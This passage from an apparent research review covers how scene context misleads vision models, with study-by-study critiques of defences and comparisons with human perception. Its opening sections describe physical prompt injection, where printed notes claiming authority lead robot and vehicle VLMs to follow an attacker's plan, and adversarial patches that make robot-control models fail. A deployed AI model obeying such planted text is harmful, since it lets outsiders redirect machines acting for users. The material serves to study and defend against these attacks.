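Printed notes mislead models through the words on them. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) set up a table with a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets. The attacker could place a note in view of the camera but had no access to the robot's software. The researchers photographed three arrangements of the table, each with 20 different misleading notes and one harmless note, one note at a time. They gave each photograph to three VLMs with each of three commands and asked for a plan. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

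Misleading notes produced the plan the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The rate was zero with the harmless note and when all the text in the photographs was covered, so the content of the notes must have caused the errors. No robot carried out the plans, so the experiment did not test the effects of a moving camera or problems with a robot's arm.

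The scene itself seems to have mattered little, since rearranging the baskets and food hardly changed the results. Notes that looked like ordinary workspace labels never worked, while notes that claimed official authority worked in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. If the models had been relying on what usually appears on such a table, the ordinary labels should have done better.

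In 99.9% of the successful trials, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models had read the text and deferred to it, which fits Liu and colleagues' description of a model reading a sign correctly but wrongly obeying it. The figure comes from a keyword search, and a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its answer. However, the results with the harmless note and the covered text support the same conclusion.

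Their account of Qwen is less convincing. They say that it resisted mainly by overlooking the notes and that it obeyed every note it mentioned, but they also report that it mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks on it. The published figures together imply that Qwen obeyed about 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen seems to have been better at rejecting the notes as well as less likely to mention them.

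Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested misleading text in front of a camera on a ground vehicle. The attacker knew the system's name but not what its user would ask. On navigation tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 80% for Llama 3.2-90B to 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Gemini models. These rates probably overstate the danger, because any response that contained a chosen word counted as a success, even one that quoted the text to reject it. Testing a harmless sign as well would have shown how often the word appeared without an attack.

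Ling and colleagues also used simulation to measure how text size and viewing angle affect the attack. In a simulated city, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 8% when the object carrying the text shrank from 13% to 3% of the image, and to 61% when the camera viewed the large text from 60 degrees to the side. Against Llama, it fell to zero with the small text and 5% at the 60-degree angle. Volunteers also found the smallest text hard to read. Distance and viewpoint therefore limit these attacks, at least partly because the text becomes too hard to read.

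All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different for current ones.

### Patterns that capture attention

An *adversarial patch* is a printed adversarial perturbation. Liu and colleagues class such patches as attacks on perception, which appear in 29 of their 58 records. (They warn that such counts measure research interest, not danger.)

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, tested patches on *vision-language-action* models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. They optimised a patch to draw the model's attention away from the object and the robot's gripper, and compared it with a random patch of the same size. The table shows how often simulated robots failed, averaged over four groups of tasks.

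| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% |

The random patch alone more than doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, producing about a third of the rise from 23.2% to 100% seen with the optimised patch. Its share of the rise was about 17% for OpenVLA-oft and about 10% for π0. This comparison shows that the optimised pattern matters, but so does the presence of a strange object, and their relative effects vary by model.

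Random patches make OpenVLA fail mainly because the model reacts badly to them, not because they cover something the robot needs to see. After Zhang and colleagues retrained its image encoder to give similar attention to the scene with and without disturbances, random patches raised its failure rate by only about 1 point. Retraining can't uncover a hidden object, so in most of the original failures the patches must have left enough of the scene visible.

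The retraining results also give some support to the attention explanation. Retraining cut OpenVLA's failures under the optimised patch from 100% to 28.6%, even though the researchers computed a new patch against the retrained model. In one group of tasks, leaving out the part of the training that corrected attention raised failures from 17.0% to 87.5%.

Zhang and colleagues used a printed patch to reduce a real robot arm's average success rate on three tasks from 72% to 23%, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Retraining brought the rate back up to 65%. They varied the camera's angle and distance, so this is good evidence that such patches work outside a simulator. But they don't report a success rate for a random patch on the real arm. If a random patch caused the same share of the drop as it did for OpenVLA in simulation, it would account for about 17 of the 49 percentage points.

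### How much of this concerns scene priors

Very little of this evidence tests scene priors directly. The text and patch studies are the largest and best controlled, but they involve weaknesses other than scene priors. The projections and the printed wall may exploit expectations about roads, but none of these tests varied how well the false object suited its surroundings while keeping everything else the same.

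The best physical evidence comes from VISIONS and ObjectNet, whose photographs include real objects in unlikely rooms. Nobody took these photographs to attack a model, but the models' errors on them suggest that a person can cause some mistakes just by moving ordinary objects. The photographs don't establish how often this would work, or from what distances and in what light.

A physical experiment could use the crossed design described for pasted objects, with the same distances, angles and lighting in both rooms. If the experiment involves a robot or car, researchers should also record what the machine does, because a wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier driving research in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets could still fail to affect the complete system.

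## Reducing a model's dependence on the scene

A model that ignored the surroundings would resist many of these manipulations, but it would also do worse on ordinary photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that uses context names 90% of objects correctly in ordinary images and 60% in incongruent ones, while a model without context scores 80% and 78%. If a fraction $p$ of the images is incongruent, their overall scores are

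$$90-30p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 80-2p.$$

The second score is higher only if $28p$ exceeds 10, so more than about 36% of the images must be incongruent. Few collections of photographs have close to that share, so an engineer who tests on ordinary images will choose the first model.

An attacker who controls the scene can make every image incongruent, in which case the first model scores 60% and the second 78%. Even 60% may be too high, because it's an average over incongruent scenes and the attacker can look for the worst ones. Xiao and colleagues found a misleading background for 87.5% of their objects.

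A good remedy would raise the 60 without lowering the 90, so a fair test has to include both. The test scenes should also come from a different source than the training scenes, because a model can learn patterns specific to the program that generated the training scenes.

### Rewarding right answers about odd scenes

Li and colleagues used the program behind ORIC-Bench to make 600 training questions, half with the answer "yes", from a separate set of MSCOCO photographs. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these questions by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight answers with its reasoning. An answer earns one point for being right and one for following the required format. The training procedure then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

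$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat r_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of the eight answers are right and all follow the format, the right ones get about +0.6 and the wrong ones about −1.7. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero, and the question teaches the model nothing about what is in the picture. A strong scene prior can cause this kind of consistent error, so the method may correct errors the model makes only sometimes more easily than those it makes consistently.

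On ORIC-Bench, training raised the macro F1 score from 79.55 to 82.79. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer hallucinations. The model reported 10.2% of the absent objects, down from 15.3%. The share of present objects it missed fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Asking the untrained model to think step by step lowered its score slightly, so the reasoning format doesn't explain the gain. Errors in MSCOCO's labels don't explain it either, because the score also rose by 5 points on 200 questions that people had answered by hand.

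The rewards check only the final answer and the format, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct answer reached by looking carefully. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that the rewards enforce reasoning grounded in the evidence.

A bigger worry is that the program picks present objects that seem unlikely in the scene and absent objects that seem likely. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to say "no" to objects that fit the scene and "yes" to objects that don't. ORIC-Bench can't reveal this, because its questions come from the same program. The best check would be POPE, whose questions mostly suit the scenes, but Li and colleagues give a POPE score only for the untrained model. They do report a gain from 87.48 to 90.49 on AMBER, another benchmark in which, by their description, the objects suit the scenes. That gain makes it unlikely that the model learned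 to answer against the scene generally, and suggests that the training did little harm on ordinary images. On HallusionBench, which includes illusions and figures, the score hardly changed.

### Training on pictures that induce hallucinations

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose training pictures by finding where a VLM goes wrong. Their program uses the detector Grounding DINO to find an object in a photograph, covers the object, and repeats both steps until the detector no longer finds it. The VLM then describes the masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the hidden object, the picture counts as a *hallucination-inducing image*. Typical cases are a bathroom without its sink and a railway without its train.

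The VLM also writes the training text. The program looks for pairs of descriptions that begin identically and then diverge, with one continuing with a sentence that is true of the masked picture and the other with a sentence that mentions something absent. Grounding DINO decides which is which. The method then trains the model to prefer the true sentence by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

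$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,v')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,v')}\right).$$

Here $v'$ is the masked picture, $x$ is the text so far, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the true and false sentences. The model being trained gives these sentences the probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training gives them $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes.

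Suppose the model initially gives "She stands beside some jars" a probability of 2% and "She stands beside the sink" 6%. Both fractions are 1 at first, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 4% and 3%, the fractions become 2 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.63. Probabilities of 1% and 0.75% would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two fractions. The loss can therefore fall even when the true sentence becomes less likely, as long as the false sentence's probability falls by a larger factor.

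Yang and colleagues explain the method using the same odds that describe a scene prior. Training can make the model more sensitive to the absence of a sink, or it can lower the odds the model assigns to a sink in any bathroom. The second change would also make the model more likely to miss a real sink that is hard to see.

The method was tested on about 800 masked pictures that had caused several models to hallucinate. The table shows how often each model's output included the hidden object, before and after training.

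| Model | Asked directly | In a description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% → 28.1% | 68.6% → 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5% → 43.8% | 67.9% → 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.5% → 9.0% | 58.0% → 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% → 2.2% | 47.0% → 17.4% |

The newer Qwen models rarely answered yes when asked whether the hidden object was visible, but about half of their descriptions mentioned it, so a yes/no test would have missed most of the problem.

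When Yang and colleagues masked random objects instead of those the model tended to hallucinate, LLaVA-1.5-7B still mentioned the masked object in 37.2% of descriptions. Random masking produced almost two thirds of the improvement, and choosing misleading scenes produced the rest.

The test photographs came from MSCOCO and the training photographs from Visual Genome, but the same program masked both. A model might therefore learn not to mention whatever a mask covers. Results on unmasked photographs suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On Object HalBench, which tests free-form descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%.

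General ability changed little. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 78.5% to 77.8% on VQAv2, a large set of questions about ordinary photographs, and rose from 66.8% to 68.6% on ScienceQA. A stronger variant, which used the masked pictures to extend an existing method called SENTINEL, trained the model to assign a lower probability to a description when the object in it was hidden. Mentions of hidden objects fell to 8.6%, but scores were lower than with SENTINEL alone, by 1.4 points on VQAv2 and 1.3 points on ScienceQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that this variant also penalises the parts of a description that remain true, which makes the model brief and overcautious.

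These tests don't measure how often a model misses real objects. The right answer to every direct question about a masked picture is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score perfectly. The scores for free descriptions count invented objects but not real ones that the model leaves out. A model that mentions fewer objects will usually invent fewer, and these tests don't show how much of the gain came from that.

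### Recognising the object and the whole image separately

Cropping an image to the object removes most of the context, much as hiding the background did in VLMBias. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, kept both views and chose between their answers. A detector called OWLv2 proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box an *objectness* score $w$. A classifier names the contents of each box with a confidence $p$, and the system keeps the box with the highest product $wp$. The same classifier also names the whole image, with confidence $p_F$. The system uses the label from the box if

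$$w\,p>w_1\,p_F,$$

where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score in the image, and otherwise uses the label for the whole image.

In the earlier kitchen example, the scene favours a dog over a sheep by 50 to 1, so a model that combines all the evidence answers "sheep" only if the animal's pixels favour a sheep by more than 50 to 1. Suppose the pixels favour a sheep by $L$ to 1 and the system has kept the box with the highest objectness score. The box then gives odds of $L$ to 1 for "sheep", and the whole image gives $50/L$ to 1 for "dog". Under this rule, the system answers "sheep" if $L>50/L$, so $L$ must exceed about 7. A reasonably clear sheep now gets the right label, but the blurred one, at 4 to 1, is still labelled a dog. The rule also mislabels a real dog whose pixels favour a sheep by between 7 and 50 to 1.

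Janouskova and colleagues tested the system with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. They didn't fine-tune either model for the results in the next table, which all come from real photographs. CounterAnimal shows the same kinds of animal on common and rare backgrounds, so it is the closest match to the example at the start of this section.

| Accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt: whole | Crop | Combined | SigLIP2: whole | Crop | Combined |
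|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

With cropping alone, SigLIP2 loses 1 point on common backgrounds and gains 0.6 on rare ones, so cropping would help overall only if more than about 60% of the backgrounds were rare. Cropping helps ConvNeXt on both kinds of background. The combined system does better than using the whole image in every row, although Janouskova and colleagues note that part of the gain comes from combining two predictions.

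ConvNeXt's gains look smaller against a fairer baseline. The network is usually tested on photographs cropped to their centre, but the "whole" column omits this crop. With the centre crop, accuracy is 76.7% on rare backgrounds and 37.5% on ObjectNet, so locating the object adds only 1.0 and 0.3 points. Locating the object helps much more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fool classifiers, where it raises accuracy from 13.8% to 25.6%.

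The rule also fails when the whole-image classifier is confidently wrong. In Spawrious, a set of generated pictures, each breed of dog has its own background during training and a different one in the test. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% when trained and tested on whole images, and 94.3% when trained and tested on crops. The combined system scored 83.0%, so adding the context back lowered the score by 11 points.

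On Hard ImageNet, whose 15 classes are closely tied to their backgrounds, the crop alone lost 17 points with SigLIP2, and the combined system lost 1.3. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the loss to the detector choosing the wrong box, since guiding it with the correct label turned the loss into a gain.

Cropping works best when one object has been substituted for another. If a model hallucinates a ball on a baseball field, there is no ball to crop, and a crop of a five-legged dog still contains everything that leads the model to expect four legs.

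### Adding people's expectations to a detector

Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, instead gave detectors more context. They argued that people often see roads without cars and so learn about a scene separately from its objects, whereas a network usually learns both from the same labelled photographs. They showed eleven participants 650 scenes without cars or people and asked how likely a car or a person was to appear in each scene, where it would be, and at what size. They trained a simple regression to predict these answers from a blurred view of the scene, then used a second classifier to combine its predictions for new scenes with the detector's own confidence.

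For cars, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.2% with Faster R-CNN and from 83.5% to 87.1% with AlexNet, an early deep network. Katti and colleagues drew the test photographs from a different collection but chose types of scene similar to the 650. Over the whole collection, the gain was about 1 percentage point.

The classifier accepted weak matches in likely scenes and, like the older gist-based system, rejected strong matches in unlikely ones. The rejections removed false alarms such as a "car" in a picture of a bar counter. Katti and colleagues didn't test incongruent objects, and the method would probably do worse on them.

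### Someone who knows the remedy

None of these four studies reports a test against an attacker who knows the remedy and adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on the robot model OpenVLA, which still failed 28.6% of its tasks after retraining.

An attacker needs only one error to succeed, even if a remedy works on average. After Li and colleagues' training, Qwen3-VL still missed 24.1% of the unexpected objects. If its errors were independent, an attacker who tried five such objects would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one that it missed, compared with 77% before the training. By the same calculation, the chance of finding at least one hallucination in five tries would fall more usefully, from 56% to 42%.

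An attacker who knows which defense a model uses can look for ways around it. Yang and colleagues' masked objects all come from MSCOCO's 80 kinds, so an attacker could try scenes that suggest an object outside that set. Against separate recognition, an attacker could add a more prominent object to draw the detector's box away from the target, or put the target where the detector tends to miss things. If the detector finds nothing, the system falls back on the whole image, and the scene can mislead it again. If a model learned to answer against what the scene suggests, ordinary scenes would mislead it.

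### Abstaining when scene and object disagree

A model can also decline to answer. *Selective prediction* means answering only when some measure of confidence exceeds a threshold, and *coverage* is the share of inputs that the model answers. Training can encourage this by penalising mistakes, which Li and colleagues' rewards didn't do. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$, then answering pays only if

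$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. But the imaginary model in the kitchen example was 93% sure that the sheep was a dog, so it would still answer.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold gives a false sense of security unless confidence falls when the evidence gets worse. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases where it doesn't fall. In these cases, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all gave the same kind of wrong answer, such as denying a visible object, with confidence above 0.99, and removing the relevant part of the picture barely changed their output. A confidence threshold would accept all of these errors. Measuring how much the output changes when the relevant part is removed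 would catch them, but this requires knowing which part is relevant, and the paper finds that it isn't the best signal for every model and benchmark.

Models also aren't good at deciding on their own when to abstain. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) included questions about spatial layout that couldn't be answered because an object was hidden. No model abstained on more than 55% of these questions while also making more than 55% of its abstentions on them.

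The two views in Janouskova and colleagues' system suggest another signal, which is to abstain when the crop and the whole image get different labels. They used the disagreement only to choose an answer, so its value for abstaining is untested. Invented numbers that fit the two models at the start of this section show what it might do:

| Out of 1,000 images | Both right | Same wrong label | Different labels |
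|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 770 | 40 | 190 |
| Incongruent | 540 | 60 | 400 |

On incongruent images, the system would give 600 answers and get 90% of them right, instead of 60% with context alone. On ordinary images, it would get 95% of its answers right but decline to answer 19% of the time, often when the model with context had the right label. Unlike the consistency checks on lists of objects, this signal doesn't flag an odd scene if both views agree about what is in it. *SIEVES* (2026) applies a related idea to VLMs. The model zooms in and supplies a crop as evidence for its answer, and the system uses that crop to judge how far to trust the answer.

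Abstaining helps only if the system has a sensible fallback. A photo service can send the picture to a person, but a car has to act within about a second. An attacker who can no longer make the car misread a scene might still make it stop by arranging scenes on which the two views disagree.

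## What comparisons with human perception can and cannot show

People use scene priors too, although a model that calls a sheep a dog because it is in a kitchen seems to make a mistake that no person would make. *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) described five relations that usually hold between an object and its setting: the object hides what is behind it, rests on something, belongs in that kind of scene, has a usual position there and has a familiar size compared with other things. In experiments with drawings of scenes shown for 150 milliseconds, people generally found it harder to detect objects that broke these relations. Most tests of vision models aim to break only one relation, by putting an object in a kind of scene where it doesn't belong, but a carelessly pasted object can break the others too.

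In 2004, Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter ran a similar experiment with edited colour photographs, which they showed for 80 ms. People named the objects correctly 14 percentage points more often when the background suited them. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) later replicated this advantage. According to Davenport's thesis, *Context in object and scene perception*, people also identify a background more accurately when it contains a plausible object.

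A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people saw the object better, because someone who glimpses a dark, round shape in a kitchen can guess "frying pan" and will often be right. Davenport (2007) argues that context affects perception itself, against the view that people process objects independently of the background and that the effect of context comes from deliberate reasoning. She reports that people named objects from the same setting more accurately than unrelated ones, whatever the background. The doubt about whether a right answer comes from perception or from the prior also arose for the Gemini model that reported more taps when it had the kitchen as context.

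### What people take from the surroundings

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) reports ten experiments that varied the amount, content and timing of context. People saw a box marking where the object would appear, then saw the photograph, usually for 200 ms, and typed one word to name the object.

When people saw only the contents of the box, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Seeing the whole photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects, but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. This fits the odds calculation, in which a prior matters most when the local evidence is weak.

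People didn't need much detail in the surroundings to benefit from them. Moderate blurring did no harm, and only heavy blurring removed the benefit. Cutting the photograph into four pieces and shuffling them made no difference, but shuffling 16 pieces lowered accuracy. Textures that kept the scene's simple visual statistics, without any recognisable content, slightly lowered accuracy. Accuracy was also lower with an incongruent scene than with no scene.

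People also used context quickly, benefiting from surroundings shown for just 25 ms before the object appeared. However, flashing a meaningless pattern, called a *mask*, straight after a picture shown for 50 or 100 ms weakened the benefit of context without lowering accuracy on objects shown without context. Many comparisons with networks use such masks to limit how long people can process a picture, so the masks may also reduce the effect of context in people.

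Zhang and colleagues compared people with CATNet, a network they built to process the object and its surroundings separately. CATNet showed many of the same patterns but gained less from context than people did on the smallest objects. For those objects, the whole photograph made CATNet 2.5 times as accurate.

### The same pictures for people and networks

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021), Jacob, Pramod and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older image classifier, on the edited photographs from earlier experiments on people. One pair showed a hatchet in a forest (congruent) and in a supermarket (incongruent). VGG-16's top answer was right 27 percentage points less often in incongruent scenes. People's accuracy had fallen by 14 points in Davenport and Potter's experiment and by 13 in a 2013 experiment by Munneke and colleagues. Jacob and colleagues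 conclude that networks are more susceptible to context than people are.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The study used only 40 pairs of scenes, so a difference of 13 points amounts to about five photographs. VGG-16's drop shrank to 20 points when the right label anywhere in its top five counted as correct. Jacob and colleagues also warn that a statistical comparison isn't straightforward, because the published variation is between people for the human results and between scenes for the network.

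Drops in percentage points are also hard to compare because they depend on the starting accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incongruent scene divides the odds of a right answer by 4 for both a person and a network. A person who starts at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. A network that starts at 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1, which fall to 0.58 to 1, or 37%. The person loses 12 points and the network loses 33, although the scene reduced their odds by the same factor.

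Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested several networks on composites from the earlier experiments, for which they also had people's answers. Their results, reported in *When Pigs Fly*, allow a comparison in odds. The table shows accuracy with a fitting background, then with an unfitting one. The number in brackets, calculated from these figures, is the factor by which the odds of a right answer fell.

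| Object size | People | CATNet | CRTNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18.8% → 5.9% (3.7) | 29.2% → 3.6% (11.0) | 43.9% → 10.6% (6.6) | 10.9% → 5.9% (2.0) |
| Small | 48.6% → 22.3% (3.3) | 46.5% → 10.9% (7.1) | 81.4% → 41.2% (6.2) | 27.3% → 20.1% (1.5) |
| Medium | 66.0% → 38.8% (3.1) | 71.2% → 24.5% (7.6) | 87.3% → 51.1% (6.6) | 53.2% → 39.0% (1.8) |
| Large | 70.7% → 59.0% (1.7) | 78.9% → 47.6% (4.1) | 87.7% → 66.4% (3.6) | 64.3% → 55.0% (1.5) |

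The two networks designed to use context depended on it more than people did at every size, while Faster R-CNN depended on it less. The researchers told Faster R-CNN where the object was, so its task differed from ordinary detection. Generalising from one network to networks as a group is therefore risky.

Pasting itself also affected people and networks differently. For the smallest objects, people's accuracy fell from 56.0% in the original photographs to 18.8% after pasting into a fitting scene, while CRTNet's fell from 50.2% to 43.9%. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that the cause may be wrong relative sizes, unnatural edges, or the loss of helpful cues specific to the original photograph. A test that uses composites can therefore lower people's accuracy for reasons other than whether an object belongs in the scene.

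### Floating mugs and giant chairs

To avoid pasting objects into images, Bomatter and colleagues ran their main test in a 3D simulation of furnished homes. They could lift a mug 25 centimetres off the table, put it in an unlikely place or enlarge it to up to four times its normal size without changing anything else. They also combined floating with unlikely places, and replaced the surroundings with plain grey or noise for comparison. People saw each image for 200 ms and typed a word.

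Each of these changes lowered people's accuracy compared with the normal scene, especially for small objects. People did much worse when small objects floated in unlikely places than when the objects had no surroundings. They also recognised enlarged objects less often than objects in the normal scene, even though a larger object should be easier to see.

Bomatter and colleagues' model, CRTNet, showed similar trends but was less accurate. It gives one answer from the object alone and another that uses the surroundings, then relies more on the first when it is confident in that answer. The simulation makes the comparison cleaner, but Bomatter and colleagues say a completely fair one is close to impossible because people have had decades of visual experience.

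### When people miss what networks find

Scene priors can also make people miss things that a network detects. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues gave 60 people one second to look for a named object, such as a toothbrush, in computer-generated scenes. In some scenes, the object was three to four times its normal size.

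People missed the giant objects more often than the normal ones, by about 13 percentage points. Eye tracking showed that even when they looked straight at the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones, so looking in the wrong place doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene, so that the toothbrush was just as large in the picture but fitted its surroundings, people found it nearly every time. The cause must therefore be the mismatch with the scene, not the object's size in the picture.

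Three detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLO, assigned about the same probability to giant objects as to normal-sized ones. But Faster R-CNN also mistook objects of the wrong size for the target when they looked similar. It labeled a computer keyboard near a person's hand as a mobile phone, with a probability of 0.5, although the keyboard was about five times as large as the hand. People rarely made such mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues argue that people use expected size to dismiss lookalikes quickly, and that this also makes them occasionally miss a real target of unusual size, such as a giant toothbrush.

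This is a reasonable explanation, but the two halves of its evidence aren't equally strong. The researchers chose the lookalikes because they had fooled Faster R-CNN, so these pictures show that the error exists but not how often it happens. They also tested the detectors on only 12 scenes from the main experiment, plus 31 others, and compared the networks' probabilities with people's yes/no answers. Not every network ignores size, since CRTNet became less accurate when Bomatter and colleagues enlarged objects.

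People got better at the task with practice. The gap in their performance between giant and normal objects persisted over most of the experiment but shrank in the last block of trials, presumably because they had learned to expect giant objects. The detectors could not adapt because their weights were fixed. A long experiment can therefore make people seem less dependent on the scene than they are when they first see something odd.

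### How time and answer options change the result

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, but in two seconds they can move their eyes to examine different parts of a photograph. An ordinary image classifier processes the whole picture once, at the same resolution throughout. This difference makes it hard to say how much viewing time people should get for a fair comparison.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) show how much the time limit matters in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and at odd angles, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each image. The images had no backgrounds, so scene priors can't explain the results.

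| Viewer | Upright | Odd angles |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, people beat the classifiers by more than 30 points at recognizing objects from odd angles. When they saw each image for only 40 ms, their advantage almost disappeared. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need the extra time to gather more evidence or to pass information back and forth between brain areas, which the masks in the timed tests would interrupt. Such gaps may not be permanent, since Gemini's score was already close to the best human score in 2024.

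The choice of answers can matter just as much. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, tested people and several models on photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. Their best model was CoCa, which is related to CLIP but can also write captions. The next table shows results for the same nine kinds of object in full photographs.

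| Test | People | CoCa |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of nine names, 50 ms for people | 86% | 92% |
| Free naming, 50 ms for people | 71% | 70% |
| Free naming, no time limit for people | 94% | 70% |

CoCa chose from 1,000 labels in tests where people named objects freely. Depending on the test, CoCa was 6 points better than people, about equal to them, or 24 points worse, so a claim that a model has "matched human vision" could be true for only some tests.

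The time limit also changed how much the surroundings mattered. At 50 ms, people's free naming was 12 points less accurate in full photographs than with the object cropped out. With no time limit, the difference was only 2 points. CoCa lost 5. Kul and Wills say that the surroundings harmed people less than models, but compared with CoCa this is true only when people had unlimited time. (About 44% of the full photographs showed the object in an unusual setting, so clutter probably explains some of these losses as well.)

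### Who writes the answer key

People usually decide which answers count as correct. For the free-naming experiments, Zhang and colleagues collected acceptable names from a separate group of people, who saw the whole photograph for as long as they liked. This is sensible because a strict label might reject "cup" for a mug, but naming habits the two groups share can raise the human score.

The choice of pictures can have the same effect. In the experiments in the last table, Kul and Wills kept only photographs in which eight volunteers all gave the object the same name. This removes bad labels, but it also removes pictures that people find ambiguous. Ollikka and colleagues' selection worked against the networks instead. About half of their odd-angle pictures had fooled EfficientNet, which they then left out of the comparison. When they checked the other half separately, people still did better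 than the classifiers.

Human-made labels can also hide differences between the cues that networks and people use. A network trained to reproduce people's labels will agree with people on many ordinary photographs of sheep, even if it relies on the grass and they rely on the wool. Their answers will differ only on pictures where one cue appears without the other.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

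Two viewers with the same score can fail on different pictures. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*. If viewers $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

of the pictures. If the actual share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, then their error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

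Suppose a person and a network each get 70 of 100 pictures right. By chance, they would both be right on 49 and both be wrong on 9, so they would agree on 58. If they agree on 58, $\kappa$ is 0, and their equal accuracy doesn't show whether they find the same pictures hard. If they agree on 90, $\kappa$ is 0.76.

The five classifiers were more consistent with one another than with people who saw the pictures for 40 ms. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people under time pressure aren't simply behaving like these networks. They suggest that people relied more on overall shape and networks more on details. For example, the networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resembled matches, while most people got it right. This explanation comes from looking at examples, not from an experiment that varied shape and detail separately. The agreement between networks may also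 be somewhat inflated, because the pictures that fooled EfficientNet tended to fool the other networks too.

This version of $\kappa$ also ignores which wrong answer a viewer gives. If a person calls the kitchen sheep a dog and a model calls it a chair, they count as agreeing. Kul and Wills found that when people and models both got a picture wrong, they often gave different wrong answers, especially in free naming. They point out that the answer formats explain part of this, since a typed word and one of 1,000 labels are less likely to match than two choices from a short list.

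Comparing whole categories can hide differences in the same way. *Large scale, high resolution comparison of the core visual object recognition* (Rajalingham et al., 2018) describes earlier studies in which networks confused mostly the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did, and others in which the networks differed drastically from them on particular images.

### Shared errors with different causes

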